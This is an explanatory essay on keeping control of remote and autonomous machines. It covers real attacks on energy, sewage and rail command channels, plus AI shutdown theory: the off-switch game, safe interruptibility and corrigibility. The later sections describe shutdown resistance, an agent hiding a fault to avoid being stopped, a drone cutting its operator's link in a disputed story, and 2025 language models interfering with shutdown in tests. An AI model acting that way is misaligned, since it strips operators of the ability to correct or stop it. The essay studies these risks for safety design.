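The first report, published in January 2026, described farms that kept running while their operators lost control of them. In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) described another attack, which stopped machinery at a smaller plant that produces heat and electricity for a district of about 50,000 residents.

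At about seven in the morning, a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. According to the staff, somebody had switched the industrial controllers to stop mode and set a password that blocked restarts. At about half past seven, the staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups, rather than trying to guess the password. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

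The attacker was active in the plant's network from about 5.30 until 10.10, so the staff began the recovery without knowing that he was still there. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the plant assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated the shutdown as a possible attack anyway.

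Resetting the controllers also deleted their logs, which made the investigation harder. The investigation took more than three months. Restoring the heating plant quickly was still the right priority in a Polish winter. A plant that can copy its logs in a few minutes should do so before a reset, even when the cause looks accidental.

The follow-up also changed the account of how the attacks were connected. The attacker had reached the heating plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with equipment at both. The network was meant to carry measurements and commands between the grid operator and each site, but it allowed any device on it to contact any other, so an attacker at one site could use it to get into another.

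CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route, and says that similar arrangements are common in Poland and elsewhere. It recommends preventing devices on these networks from contacting one another. A plant that cannot check how its provider has configured the network should trust that network no more than the public internet. The same advice would apply to a yard where a dozen trucks share one private mobile network, because each truck needs to reach the control room but few need to reach each other.

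### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

Ten years earlier, attackers had used a command channel to cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They struck three distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is based mainly on interviews with the companies' staff because the American team could not examine the technical evidence independently. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

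The attackers remotely operated the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at substations. The breakers opened because the attackers had taken over a station that was already authorized to send them commands.

They then made it hard for the operators to reverse what they had done. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by a security-training institute and the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, lists several steps:

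- The attackers locked the operators out of their workstations.
- They disabled the devices that passed commands from the control network to the substations, so that the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even after recovering their screens. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges".
- At one company or more, they arranged for the backup power supply to switch off as well.
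- They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting that their lights were out.

The number of disconnected substations is uncertain. SANS and E-ISAC put it at 27 or more across the three companies but suspected that 27 was too low, and they also list 30 at one company alone. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US research programme on the security of industrial equipment, gives more than 50, which fits the other evidence better.

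The companies restored power without their control systems. Crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reports that all customers had electricity again within three to six hours. The companies were still running under constraints when the American team described the attack two months later.

Recovery by hand depends on having enough people. If there are *N* substations and *c* crews, and each substation takes *h* hours including the drive, the work takes roughly *N·h/c* hours. In a hypothetical case of 50 substations at an hour each, 25 crews need two hours and five crews need ten. SANS has warned that utilities which rely more heavily on automation may not be able to restore large areas this way. A company that automates its substations can save money by employing fewer crews, but it then has fewer people to send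 when the automation is sabotaged, and those people will have had less practice.

Manual operation has its own risks, because nobody in a control room can see the whole network while crews switch parts of it back on.

CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation, and to practise running or shutting down the process in that condition. SANS and E-ISAC suggest limiting each workstation to part of the network, so that an attacker who captured the workstation for the eastern substations could not use it to open breakers in the west. A yard could do the same by letting each desk command four trucks instead of all twelve, but if one desk failed, its neighbour would have no authority to take over its trucks.

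They also want defenders to be ready to cut off remote control themselves. The operators of a captured channel may have to disconnect it before the attacker does more harm, which triggers the lost-link response in every machine on that channel. If that response is to continue the mission, disconnecting also removes the last chance of calling the machine back. A designer who expects the link to be lost only by accident may never have considered that the owner might cut it on purpose.

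In Ukraine, the attackers first put the breakers in a harmful position and then disabled the command channel. In Poland, the attackers disabled the farms' channel while the equipment was running as its operators wanted, so losing the channel alone caused customers little trouble.

### Forged commands at Maroochy Shire

An attacker can also leave the channel working and send his own commands through it. In early 2000, the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire, a coastal district in Queensland, Australia, developed faults that nobody could explain. The system had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that received commands by radio from a central computer. Pumps did not run when they should have. Alarms did not reach the central computer, which also lost contact with some of the stations.

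The person responsible was a former site supervisor of Hunter Watertech, the contractor that had installed the system. The district council had turned him down for a job. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, report that he drove around the area on at least 46 occasions in eight weeks, sending radio commands to the pumping equipment. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and hotel grounds. That is only about half an hour's flow through the whole system, but it was concentrated in a few places, where it killed marine life and turned a creek black.

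The engineers at first blamed the installation, but the settings at the pumping stations kept changing after they reinstalled all the software. CyOTE (2025) notes that some alarms were false while others never sounded, so operators could not rely on them. The absence of an alarm could mean that all the pumps were running or that someone had disabled the alarms.

One of the contractor's employees then began recording all the radio traffic. Some of the harmful messages carried the number of pumping station 14, but when he visited the station he found it working properly and saw no sign of tampering. He gave the real station a new number, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. He was able to exclude the false messages for a while, until the attacker used another station's number. The system had no way to stop someone else from using a station's number, so the number could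 not reliably identify the sender.

The central computer could not control the pumps properly, so technicians had to travel to each affected station and fix it. The faults ended only when police stopped the attacker's car in April and found the radio equipment in it. He received a two-year prison sentence.

At Maroochy and at the Polish heating plant, the people in charge first mistook sabotage for an engineering error. This was a sensible first guess, since mistakes and worn parts cause far more faults than saboteurs do. Companies also often make the opposite mistake, blaming an ordinary failure on unrelated malicious software they find afterwards. For this reason, the SANS specialists were sceptical when the Ukrainian government first blamed a cyber attack for its power cuts. Staff don't need to settle the cause at once if they keep the records that would settle it later. If settings change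 again after a clean reinstallation, staff should consider sabotage much more likely.

### Stops that obey anyone

On the night of 25 August 2023, more than 20 trains stopped near Szczecin in north-western Poland after somebody transmitted the "radio-stop", an emergency signal that lets railway staff stop nearby trains remotely. The transport news site CFTS reported that the trains stopped at about 11:30 pm and that traffic resumed at about 2 am. By the end of the weekend, false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023).

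False alarms stopped trains again on 29 August. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* cites figures from the track operator, PKP PLK, showing that 25 passenger trains in four regions were delayed by an average of seven minutes. By then prosecutors had charged two men over false signals, and police confirmed that one of the suspects was a police officer.

PKP PLK said that passengers had been in no danger, because the radio-stop is separate from the signalling that controls rail traffic. For most of these trains that was probably right, since the system brought them to a stop, which its designers intended as the safe state. Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), later announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had used the radio-stop for more than a year to halt trains on bridges in Wrocław, and said he had created a risk of a major rail disaster. The two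 judgements concern different incidents, but a stopped train is clearly safer in some places than in others.

The Wrocław case also shows how slowly a railway can fix a weakness like this. In 2023 the head of PKP PLK said the company would greatly speed up the replacement of analogue radios with digital ones, which would make false signals much harder to send, but a man in Wrocław could still stop trains with a false signal in 2025. According to Radio Kraków, the PKP PLK head put the cost at about 200 million zloty, most of it for the train companies, and said every company involved in rail traffic would have to change.

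A stop signal that anyone can send has a real advantage. In an emergency, the person who sees the danger may have a few seconds and no password. Let *g* be the share of stop signals that are genuine, *H* the harm of ignoring a genuine one and *D* the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is the better policy as long as

*g·H > (1 − g)·D*, or equivalently *g > D/(D + H)*.

If ignoring a genuine stop signal is 10,000 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily, a train should stop even when only one stop signal in 10,000 is genuine. By that reasoning, stopping was the correct response for the Polish trains.

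The harm *D* from a false stop grows with the number of machines the signal reaches, though. Stopping one train delays it by a few minutes, but stopping every train in a region can paralyse the network. Frequent false stops also tempt staff to disconnect the receiver. Requiring a secret key would keep strangers out, but it would also block a genuine warning from somebody without the key. Limiting how many machines each signal reaches would partly solve the problem without a key. The button on the side of a yard truck should stop only that truck, not the other eleven, and the authority to stop the whole fleet can be limited to a much smaller group of people.

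### The brake link at the end of a train

On American freight trains, a device on the last wagon sends data to the locomotive by radio, and on many trains the driver can also use it to let air out of the brake pipe at the rear. This lets the driver brake the rear of the train even when a closed cock blocks the pipe.

In July 2025 the US government warned that the link did not properly check who was sending the commands. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), the September version of the notice, says an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. A brake failure would be much more serious than anything the Polish signals did, because the radio-stop could only stop a train, which is its safe state.

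CISA had received no reports of an actual attack of this kind, and says an attacker could not carry one out over the internet. The industry's association is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace the old ones. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025) reports that the industry had known about the problem for some 20 years. Equipment that many manufacturers make and many railways share is slow to replace, so a design that accepts commands from any sender can stay in use for decades after engineers have recognised it as a mistake.

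### A healthy connection and an unsafe drone

Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* that the connection indicator can mislead an operator who suspects sabotage. She will probably check it first. They studied drone control over 5G mobile networks under several kinds of interference, and counted an attack as successful only if it made control unsafe without cleanly breaking the connection.

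In one test on a commercial 5G system, 12 of 210 commands never reached the drone during the recorded period, even though the drone and its ground station stayed connected. The median round trip took about 25 milliseconds, but the slowest one per cent took 0.6 seconds or more. In another experiment, the operator's station showed an apparently normal session while the drone followed a command that somebody had altered on the way.

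The results come from a laboratory, where software stood in for the drone and its ground station, and most of the work used a simulated network with no real radio link. Sonaglio and colleagues do not claim that every commercial network would fail in the same way or as often. But one counterexample is enough to show that a connected drone may not be controllable.

The yard truck's heartbeat timer would not detect either problem. A 0.6-second delay would be shorter than the one-second timeout, and the heartbeats would keep arriving while somebody altered the commands.

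### How much did local control help?

People on the spot could limit the harm in some of these attacks much more than in others.

| Attack | What people on the spot could do | How far it limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Travel to unstaffed substations and repair the equipment | Hardly tested, because the farms kept generating |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Wipe the controllers and reload their programs | A great deal: the outage was short and nobody lost heat |
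| Ukrainian electricity companies, 2015 | Close the breakers by hand | A great deal: power returned in three to six hours |
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Correct the pumping stations one at a time | Partly: the attacker kept causing new faults for weeks |
| Polish railways, 2023 | Get the trains moving again after a false stop | Somewhat: it shortened the delays but could not prevent the stops |

The heating plant did well because its staff were already there and had backup copies of the programs. Ukraine had crews to send, and its breakers had manual controls that worked without the devices the attackers had disabled. A local screen or button that relied on a damaged computer would not have helped those crews, and at some of the Polish farms the attackers had destroyed the local computers too.

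At Maroochy, the technicians could correct a station, but it kept accepting radio commands after they left, so the next forged message could undo their work. Ships avoid this problem by letting the engineers take control of the engine without the bridge being able to take it back. A switch at each pumping station that disconnected the radio would have made a repair last, but it would also have cut off the council's control room, and the council could not have kept a technician at each of the 142 stations.

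Unlike most autonomous machines, breakers and pumps stay in one place, so a crew that arrives three hours late can still close a breaker. A crew cannot walk up to a drone in flight or safely approach a moving truck.

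## Could the machine itself defeat the override?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference a story about a drone that attacked its own command channel. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) retells the story. A simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. Its training rewarded it for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

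No such simulation took place. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, published a correction from Hamilton, who said he had misspoken and the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact could not establish where it came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome", so the story is evidence only of what he considered plausible.

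How plausible this scenario is depends largely on the drone's lost-link rule. Destroying the tower raises the drone's score only if the drone may attack when it receives no signal. If each attack needs explicit approval, losing the tower prevents the drone from attacking any later targets. The drone could still raise its score by obtaining approvals it should not have, for instance by sending the operator a misleading picture.

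### Why a goal can conflict with a stop

Researchers call a system an "agent" if it estimates how well each available action would serve its goal and takes the one it expects to serve the goal best. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry about stopping such a system to Alan Turing, who spoke on the radio in 1951 of "turning off the power at strategic moments". Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. His argument contradicts the view of some people that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself.

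Suppose the yard truck's software scores one point for each trailer it delivers and predicts 20 more deliveries before the shift ends. Stopping the truck until then would lose those 20 points, so a plan in which the stop button fails scores higher than one in which it works. This is true even if the software gets no points for staying on.

Most driving software could not plan to defeat an override, because it chooses only steering, speed and braking. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) says it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. The problem arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, manipulating the people who might press it or building another agent without a shutdown button.

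Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument from goals needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. An agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Staying on could then help with deliveries but still lower the total score. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He is writing about machines that could cause an existential catastrophe, but the objection applies equally to a truck that loses 1,000 points for ignoring an operator. The difficulty then shifts to the designers, who have to write or train a score that reliably gives the operator's wishes enough weight.

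### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game between a robot and a human, the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the value of the outcome to the human, but it is uncertain what that value is.

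Suppose the yard truck's onboard controller proposes to reverse into a bay. It estimates that the manoeuvre is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the operator always judges correctly, she allows the good manoeuvre and stops the bad one. The three choices are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- waiting for the operator: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
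- switching off: 0

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected harm the operator prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

Real operators make mistakes. If this one errs with probability *e*, she stops a good manoeuvre or allows a bad one that often, and waiting is worth

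*0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e*.

This equals 4, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 1/3. If she errs more often, the controller scores higher by bypassing her.

The threshold drops quickly as the controller becomes more confident. If *q* is its probability that the manoeuvre is good, and *q* is high enough for acting to be better than switching off, waiting loses its advantage at *e = 2(1 − q)/(2 − q)*.

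| Controller's confidence that the manoeuvre is good | Value of acting at once | Operator error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

A controller that is certain its manoeuvre is good has a reason to bypass anyone who sometimes stops good manoeuvres by mistake. Bypassing them is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. But a controller that is wrongly certain would also bypass a competent operator.

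Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a more realistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth *U* with probability *1/(1 + exp(−U/β))*, where a larger *β* means poorer judgement. With *β* = 10, the yard operator would wrongly stop the good manoeuvre 27% of the time but allow the harmful one only 12%. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, so the controller would still wait.

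Correcting overconfidence by making the controller uncertain about everything would leave it unable to distinguish good actions from bad ones, and so of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot less valuable to its owner, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide what to do. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result by Garber and colleagues, who found that private information can lead even a robot with the right goal to resist shutdown. For example, the truck might detect a lorry approaching from behind that the operator cannot see, and calculate that her stop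 order is a mistake.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the most serious objection, which is that the result requires an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and nobody has a dependable way to build one. The game therefore gives a reason to hope that a well-designed machine would let itself be stopped, but it offers little protection against badly designed machines, which most need to be stopped.

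### When the controller knows the channel is dead

The robot has a reason to accept a stop only if the stop carries information about the action. If stops were random and the manoeuvre went ahead with probability *p*, waiting would be worth 4*p*, which is never more than the 4 from acting at once. A lost-link stop is much like a random one, because a stack of containers blocks the radio whether or not the manoeuvre is a good idea.

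Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game is easy to extend to a dead channel, a case they do not analyse. If the controller assigns zero probability to an answer arriving, waiting leaves the truck idle and is worth 0, while acting at once is still worth 4, so the controller acts. If it assigns probability *L* to the channel working, waiting for an operator who never errs is worth 8*L*, so it waits only if *L* is more than a half.

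Acting is the right choice if the controller's estimates are right. But if the manoeuvre is actually harmful half the time, acting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, and the operator who would have caught the mistake cannot be reached. Losing the link removes both the operator's correction and the controller's reason to wait for it. The lost-link response should therefore be a fixed rule that the planning software cannot weigh against its other options.

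A fixed rule also changes what the controller gains by cutting its own link, as the drone did in Hamilton's story. If the operator never errs, the controller has no reason to cut the link, because doing so would lower the value of its best choice from 8 to 4. If she errs half the time, waiting is worth only 2, so a controller that may act during silence gains by cutting the link. If silence always stops the truck, cutting the link is worth 0.

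### Learning to avoid interruptions

A machine can also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which earns it nothing. The outdoor job therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so shutdowns meant only to keep the robot dry also teach it to favor staying indoors.

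Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether an agent does so depends on its learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r + γ ×* (the highest estimate among the actions available next)
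- Sarsa: *r + γ ×* (the estimate for the action actually taken next)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose the yard truck is about to enter a lane where driving on is worth 10 and braking is worth 0. The immediate reward for entering is 0 and *γ* is 0.9. An operator makes the truck brake in that lane half the time. The target for entering the lane is 9 under Q-learning, which ignores the forced braking, but averages 4.5 under Sarsa. If a back route is worth 6, Sarsa sends the truck that way, while Q-learning still sends it through the lane. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

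The back route could be dangerous if it runs behind containers that block the radio. If the truck keeps driving when it loses its link, training with Sarsa could lead it to favor the part of the yard where nobody can stop it, even though its software doesn't represent an operator or a radio. If the truck brakes when it loses its link, it would learn to avoid that part of the yard instead.

The proof has demanding assumptions. The designer must have chosen the right reward, and the agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, and it must ignore some interruptions early in its training because they could otherwise prevent it from exploring enough. In one version of the proof, a press of the button takes effect with probability at most *1 − c/√n*, where *n* is the number of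 times the agent has been in that situation and *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the agent ignores at least one press in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. Either rate is unacceptable in a yard with people in it, though harmless in a simulator.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments, adds that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the interruption replaces the agent's action rather than holding the agent in place. A brake on a separate circuit holds the truck in place. If the controller commands forward while the brake is on, the truck doesn't move, and the learning software may learn a low value for driving forward there. Engineers who train the software on records from the yard should therefore record the stop, not the controller's command, as the action taken.

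### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too. A corrigible agent should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. For example, a corrigible yard truck would report a torn stop wire before anyone needed the stop button.

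They then tried to write a score that would make an agent obey a shutdown button and not try to influence whether anybody pressed it. The agent gets its normal score if nobody presses the button and a fixed amount *c* for shutting down if somebody does, but *c* is hard to choose.

Suppose the truck's normal work is worth 10, and there is a 0.5 chance that somebody will press the button. The truck can reduce that chance to 0.1 by hiding a fault from the operator, or raise it to 0.9 by driving erratically. Either trick reduces the value of its normal work by 1.

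| Value of shutting down, *c* | Leave the button alone | Hide the fault | Drive erratically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

If *c* is too low, the truck scores highest by preventing a stop, and if *c* is too high, by provoking one. In this example, neither action raises its score while *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. If the penalties for these actions are close to zero, *c* has to be almost exactly 10. Setting *c* equal to the value of carrying on is called utility indifference, because the truck then scores the same whether or not somebody presses the button.

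An indifferent truck has no reason to protect the button either. If the stop wire breaks, the truck's expected score stays the same, and stopping to report the fault would only delay it. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an indifferent agent also doesn't prepare for a possible shutdown, so it may create other agents that don't obey shutdown commands. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that the score for shutting down has to be calculated for the right moment. If shutting down earns only what the agent would expect once it has reached the button, the agent may still score higher by taking a route that avoids the button.

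Soares and colleagues also reject two simpler remedies. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition does not cover. Uncertainty about the goal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later developed as a remedy, does not help if the programmers made a mistake in how the agent resolves that uncertainty. In their example, Soares and colleagues describe an agent that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction, which might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

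Their paper left the problem open, and later proposals have tried not to rely on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* describes a framework by Nayebi that uses a lexicographic score, which ranks goals in strict order, as a precedence switch ranks stations. If obeying a stop comes first, no number of delivered trailers can outweigh it. Taken literally, such a score would also give up any number of deliveries for a tiny improvement in the chance of obeying, so the designer has to define the first goal very carefully.

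Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that these agents choose a long run no more often than a short one, however many more coins the long run offers. A delivery drone trained this way might be easy to recall but have no reason to recharge its battery.

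### Resistance or fault?

Some leading language models of 2025 interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but Thorstad reports that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up with three models. This suggests that at least some of the models had misinterpreted their instructions, which is a different problem from having a goal that conflicts with being shut down.

When a machine fails to respond to a stop command, the cause is usually an ordinary fault rather than a goal that a shutdown would frustrate. A fault kept the satellite Galaxy 15 from responding to its operator's commands for more than eight months. A truck with a stuck brake valve may also appear, from the control room, to be resisting the command.

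A truck may fail to stop because of a fault in its command channel or brakes, or because its driving software is scored in a way that discourages stopping. Engineers can begin to tell these causes apart on a closed test track. They first replace the driving software with a simple program that only commands slow forward motion, and press the stop button. If the truck keeps moving, the problem lies in the command channel or the brakes. If it stops, they restore the driving software and repeat the test with different numbers of trailers left to deliver. That number wouldn't affect a stuck valve, so if the truck fails to stop more often when stopping would lower its score more, the score is probably part of the cause. Radio traffic has to stay the same in every test, because heavier traffic could also delay the stop command.

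Unlike a stuck valve, which can be fixed by replacing it, goal-driven software may find another way around a stop when one is blocked. In Hamilton's story, training the drone not to attack the operator led it to attack the tower. A designer should therefore treat such software like a saboteur who already has access to the onboard controller, and put the last-resort stop where that controller cannot affect it. Soares and colleagues warn against relying on limits alone, because a capable agent might find a way around ones that seemed solid to its makers. They would rather build a system that never looks for a way around them. Until designers can show that they have built one, an operator needs a stop that works whether a truck keeps moving because of a fault or because of the software's goal.

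## How can a last-resort stop survive the loss of everything else?

An ordinary stop command can be defeated by a dead radio, a torn wire, a captured control room, or driving software with a badly written score. The yard truck's last-resort stop has to work despite any one of these, and preferably despite several at once. A designer can build it by adding a part to handle each threat in turn, then asking what would defeat that part.

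### Building the stop

The first case is an onboard controller that has frozen or does not respond to the stop command. The truck's battery feeds the drive motor through a contactor, a heavy relay that stays closed only while current flows through its coil. That current runs through a loop of wire with several switches in a row. The same loop powers the valves that hold off the spring brakes. If any switch opens, the motor loses its supply and the springs apply the brakes. The onboard controller can have its own switch in the loop to stop the truck, but it has no connection that bypasses the others, so its software cannot prevent a stop. The steering needs a separate supply because the truck still has to steer while it slows down.

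Each switch can also open by mistake. If there are five and each does so once every 200 days on average, the truck stops needlessly about every 40 days.

The loop does nothing until something opens a switch, and a faulty controller may speed the truck towards the gate when nobody is watching. So the designer adds a monitor, a small separate computer with its own speed and position sensors. It opens its switch if the truck goes too fast, leaves its permitted area or fails to slow down after a stop command.

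*Unmanned aerial vehicle flight control system* (Rangarajan, 2018), a Boeing patent, describes a similar monitor for drones. The monitor checks commands from the computer that runs the mission. If a command is invalid, or would make the drone turn or climb too sharply, the monitor disconnects that computer and lets a "safety module" guide the flight.

Two details of the patent would be weaknesses on the truck. The monitor and the mission computer may be programs on the same processor, where one crash could stop both. The monitor may also give control back when the mission computer signals that it is working normally. A faulty or captured computer could send that signal, so a person should have to reset the monitor.

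The monitor also needs its own battery. Low supply voltage can leave a computer running but making errors, and if the monitor and controller share a supply, both may make errors at the same time. If the monitor's battery runs flat, its switch should open.

The stop must also survive damage between the control room and the loop. The remote-stop receiver may fail with its switch closed, or a crushed cable may let current bypass the switch. The truck therefore has a second receiver that can break the loop on its own, using a different radio network, a separate antenna and a cable along the other side of the truck.

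Neither receiver helps if somebody has captured the control room. For that case, the truck has a handle on each side that opens an air valve through a mechanical rod. The spring brakes then come on without electricity or software. The handle should lock in the stop position so nobody can restart the truck remotely while a worker is underneath it.

A worker may be absent or unable to reach a moving truck, so the preset response works without anyone acting. If the truck loses electricity or air pressure, its spring brakes come on automatically.

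| What has failed | What can still stop the truck |
|---|---|
| The onboard controller has frozen | The monitor, either remote stop or a handle |
| The controller and the monitor have both frozen with their switches closed | Either remote stop or a handle |
| Both radio networks are silent | The receivers, which open the loop after a timeout |
| An attacker has the control room and nobody is in the yard | The monitor, but only if the truck breaks a limit that it checks |
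| The main battery is dead | The springs |
| The brake linings are soaked in oil | Nothing in this design |

The last row is the most serious, because every other row relies on the same brakes. Separate air circuits for two axles would protect against a seized valve, but oil on all the linings or ice on the ground would still prevent both axles from stopping the machine. The main protection against ice is a lower speed limit.

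### What a second channel is worth

Suppose each remote-stop channel fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, or one in a million. But some faults disable both, such as a flooded equipment box or a mistake that one technician makes twice. Let *q* be the probability that a given channel fails on demand, and *β* the share of those failures that also disable the other. The probability that both fail is then

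*βq + ((1 − β)q)²*.

With *q* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. Their sum is about 5.1 in 100,000, roughly 51 times the probability for independent channels. A company whose trucks make 1,000 such demands a year would expect both channels to fail together about once in 20 years, rather than once in 1,000 years.

The table shows what a third channel adds, assuming that a shared failure disables all three.

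| Share of failures in common | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 5.1 in 100,000 | 5.0 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 10.1 in 100,000 | 10.0 in 100,000 |

If the channels have even 1% of their failures in common, a third channel of the same kind adds almost no protection. The money is better spent on finding what makes the first two fail together, or on replacing one of them with something that works differently, such as the mechanical handle.

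Published designs sometimes leave out the term for shared failures. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) propose drones with a safety monitor on separate hardware, a concept they have not yet built. For navigation, they give each drone two channels that each fail about once in 10,000 hours. They square that rate and get 10⁻⁸ an hour, ten times better than their target of 10⁻⁷.

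If 5% of the failures were shared, the result would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 50 times worse than the target. To meet the target, the channels could share no more than about 0.09% of their failures. Giacomossi and colleagues also make the drone land as soon as one channel fails. This is a sensible precaution against successive failures, but it doesn't protect against an event that disables both channels at once.

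### Why a saboteur breaks the calculation

Both figures, one in a million and 5.1 in 100,000, cover only accidental faults. Neither holds against a saboteur, who can disable both channels when somebody needs the stop, as with the truck's two radio links. If such attacks coincided with one in every 10,000 demands for the stop, they would add 10 failures per 100,000 demands, more than all the accidental failures combined. Nobody can measure the rate of such attacks in advance, and it could change suddenly, for example if the company dismissed an angry technician.

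A designer can test a last-resort stop by counting what a saboteur would need to defeat it. If a single password, maintenance laptop or software update can change both receivers and the monitor, the saboteur needs only that. The designer can give the receivers different keys, keep the monitor's software off the network, and require two people to change its limits. The mechanical handle adds another obstacle because nobody can disable it remotely.

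The loop also makes it easier for a saboteur to stop the truck than to keep it moving against its operator's wishes. He can stop it by opening a single switch, but to keep it moving he has to defeat every switch that could open. This is the safer arrangement for a truck in a yard, but it would be the more dangerous one for an aircraft.

### The Global Hawk that obeyed another range

Test ranges fit many missiles and drones with a flight-termination system. If the vehicle threatens people on the ground, the system destroys it or brings it down. On 29 March 1999, one of these systems worked as designed but ended the flight of an aircraft that nobody wanted to destroy.

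The aircraft was a Global Hawk, a US Air Force reconnaissance drone with a 116-foot (35-metre) wingspan, flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California. At about 41,000 feet, it rolled onto its back in view of an accompanying plane. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, it shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a "death spiral". The termination command had no override. The crash destroyed the $45 million aircraft but injured nobody.

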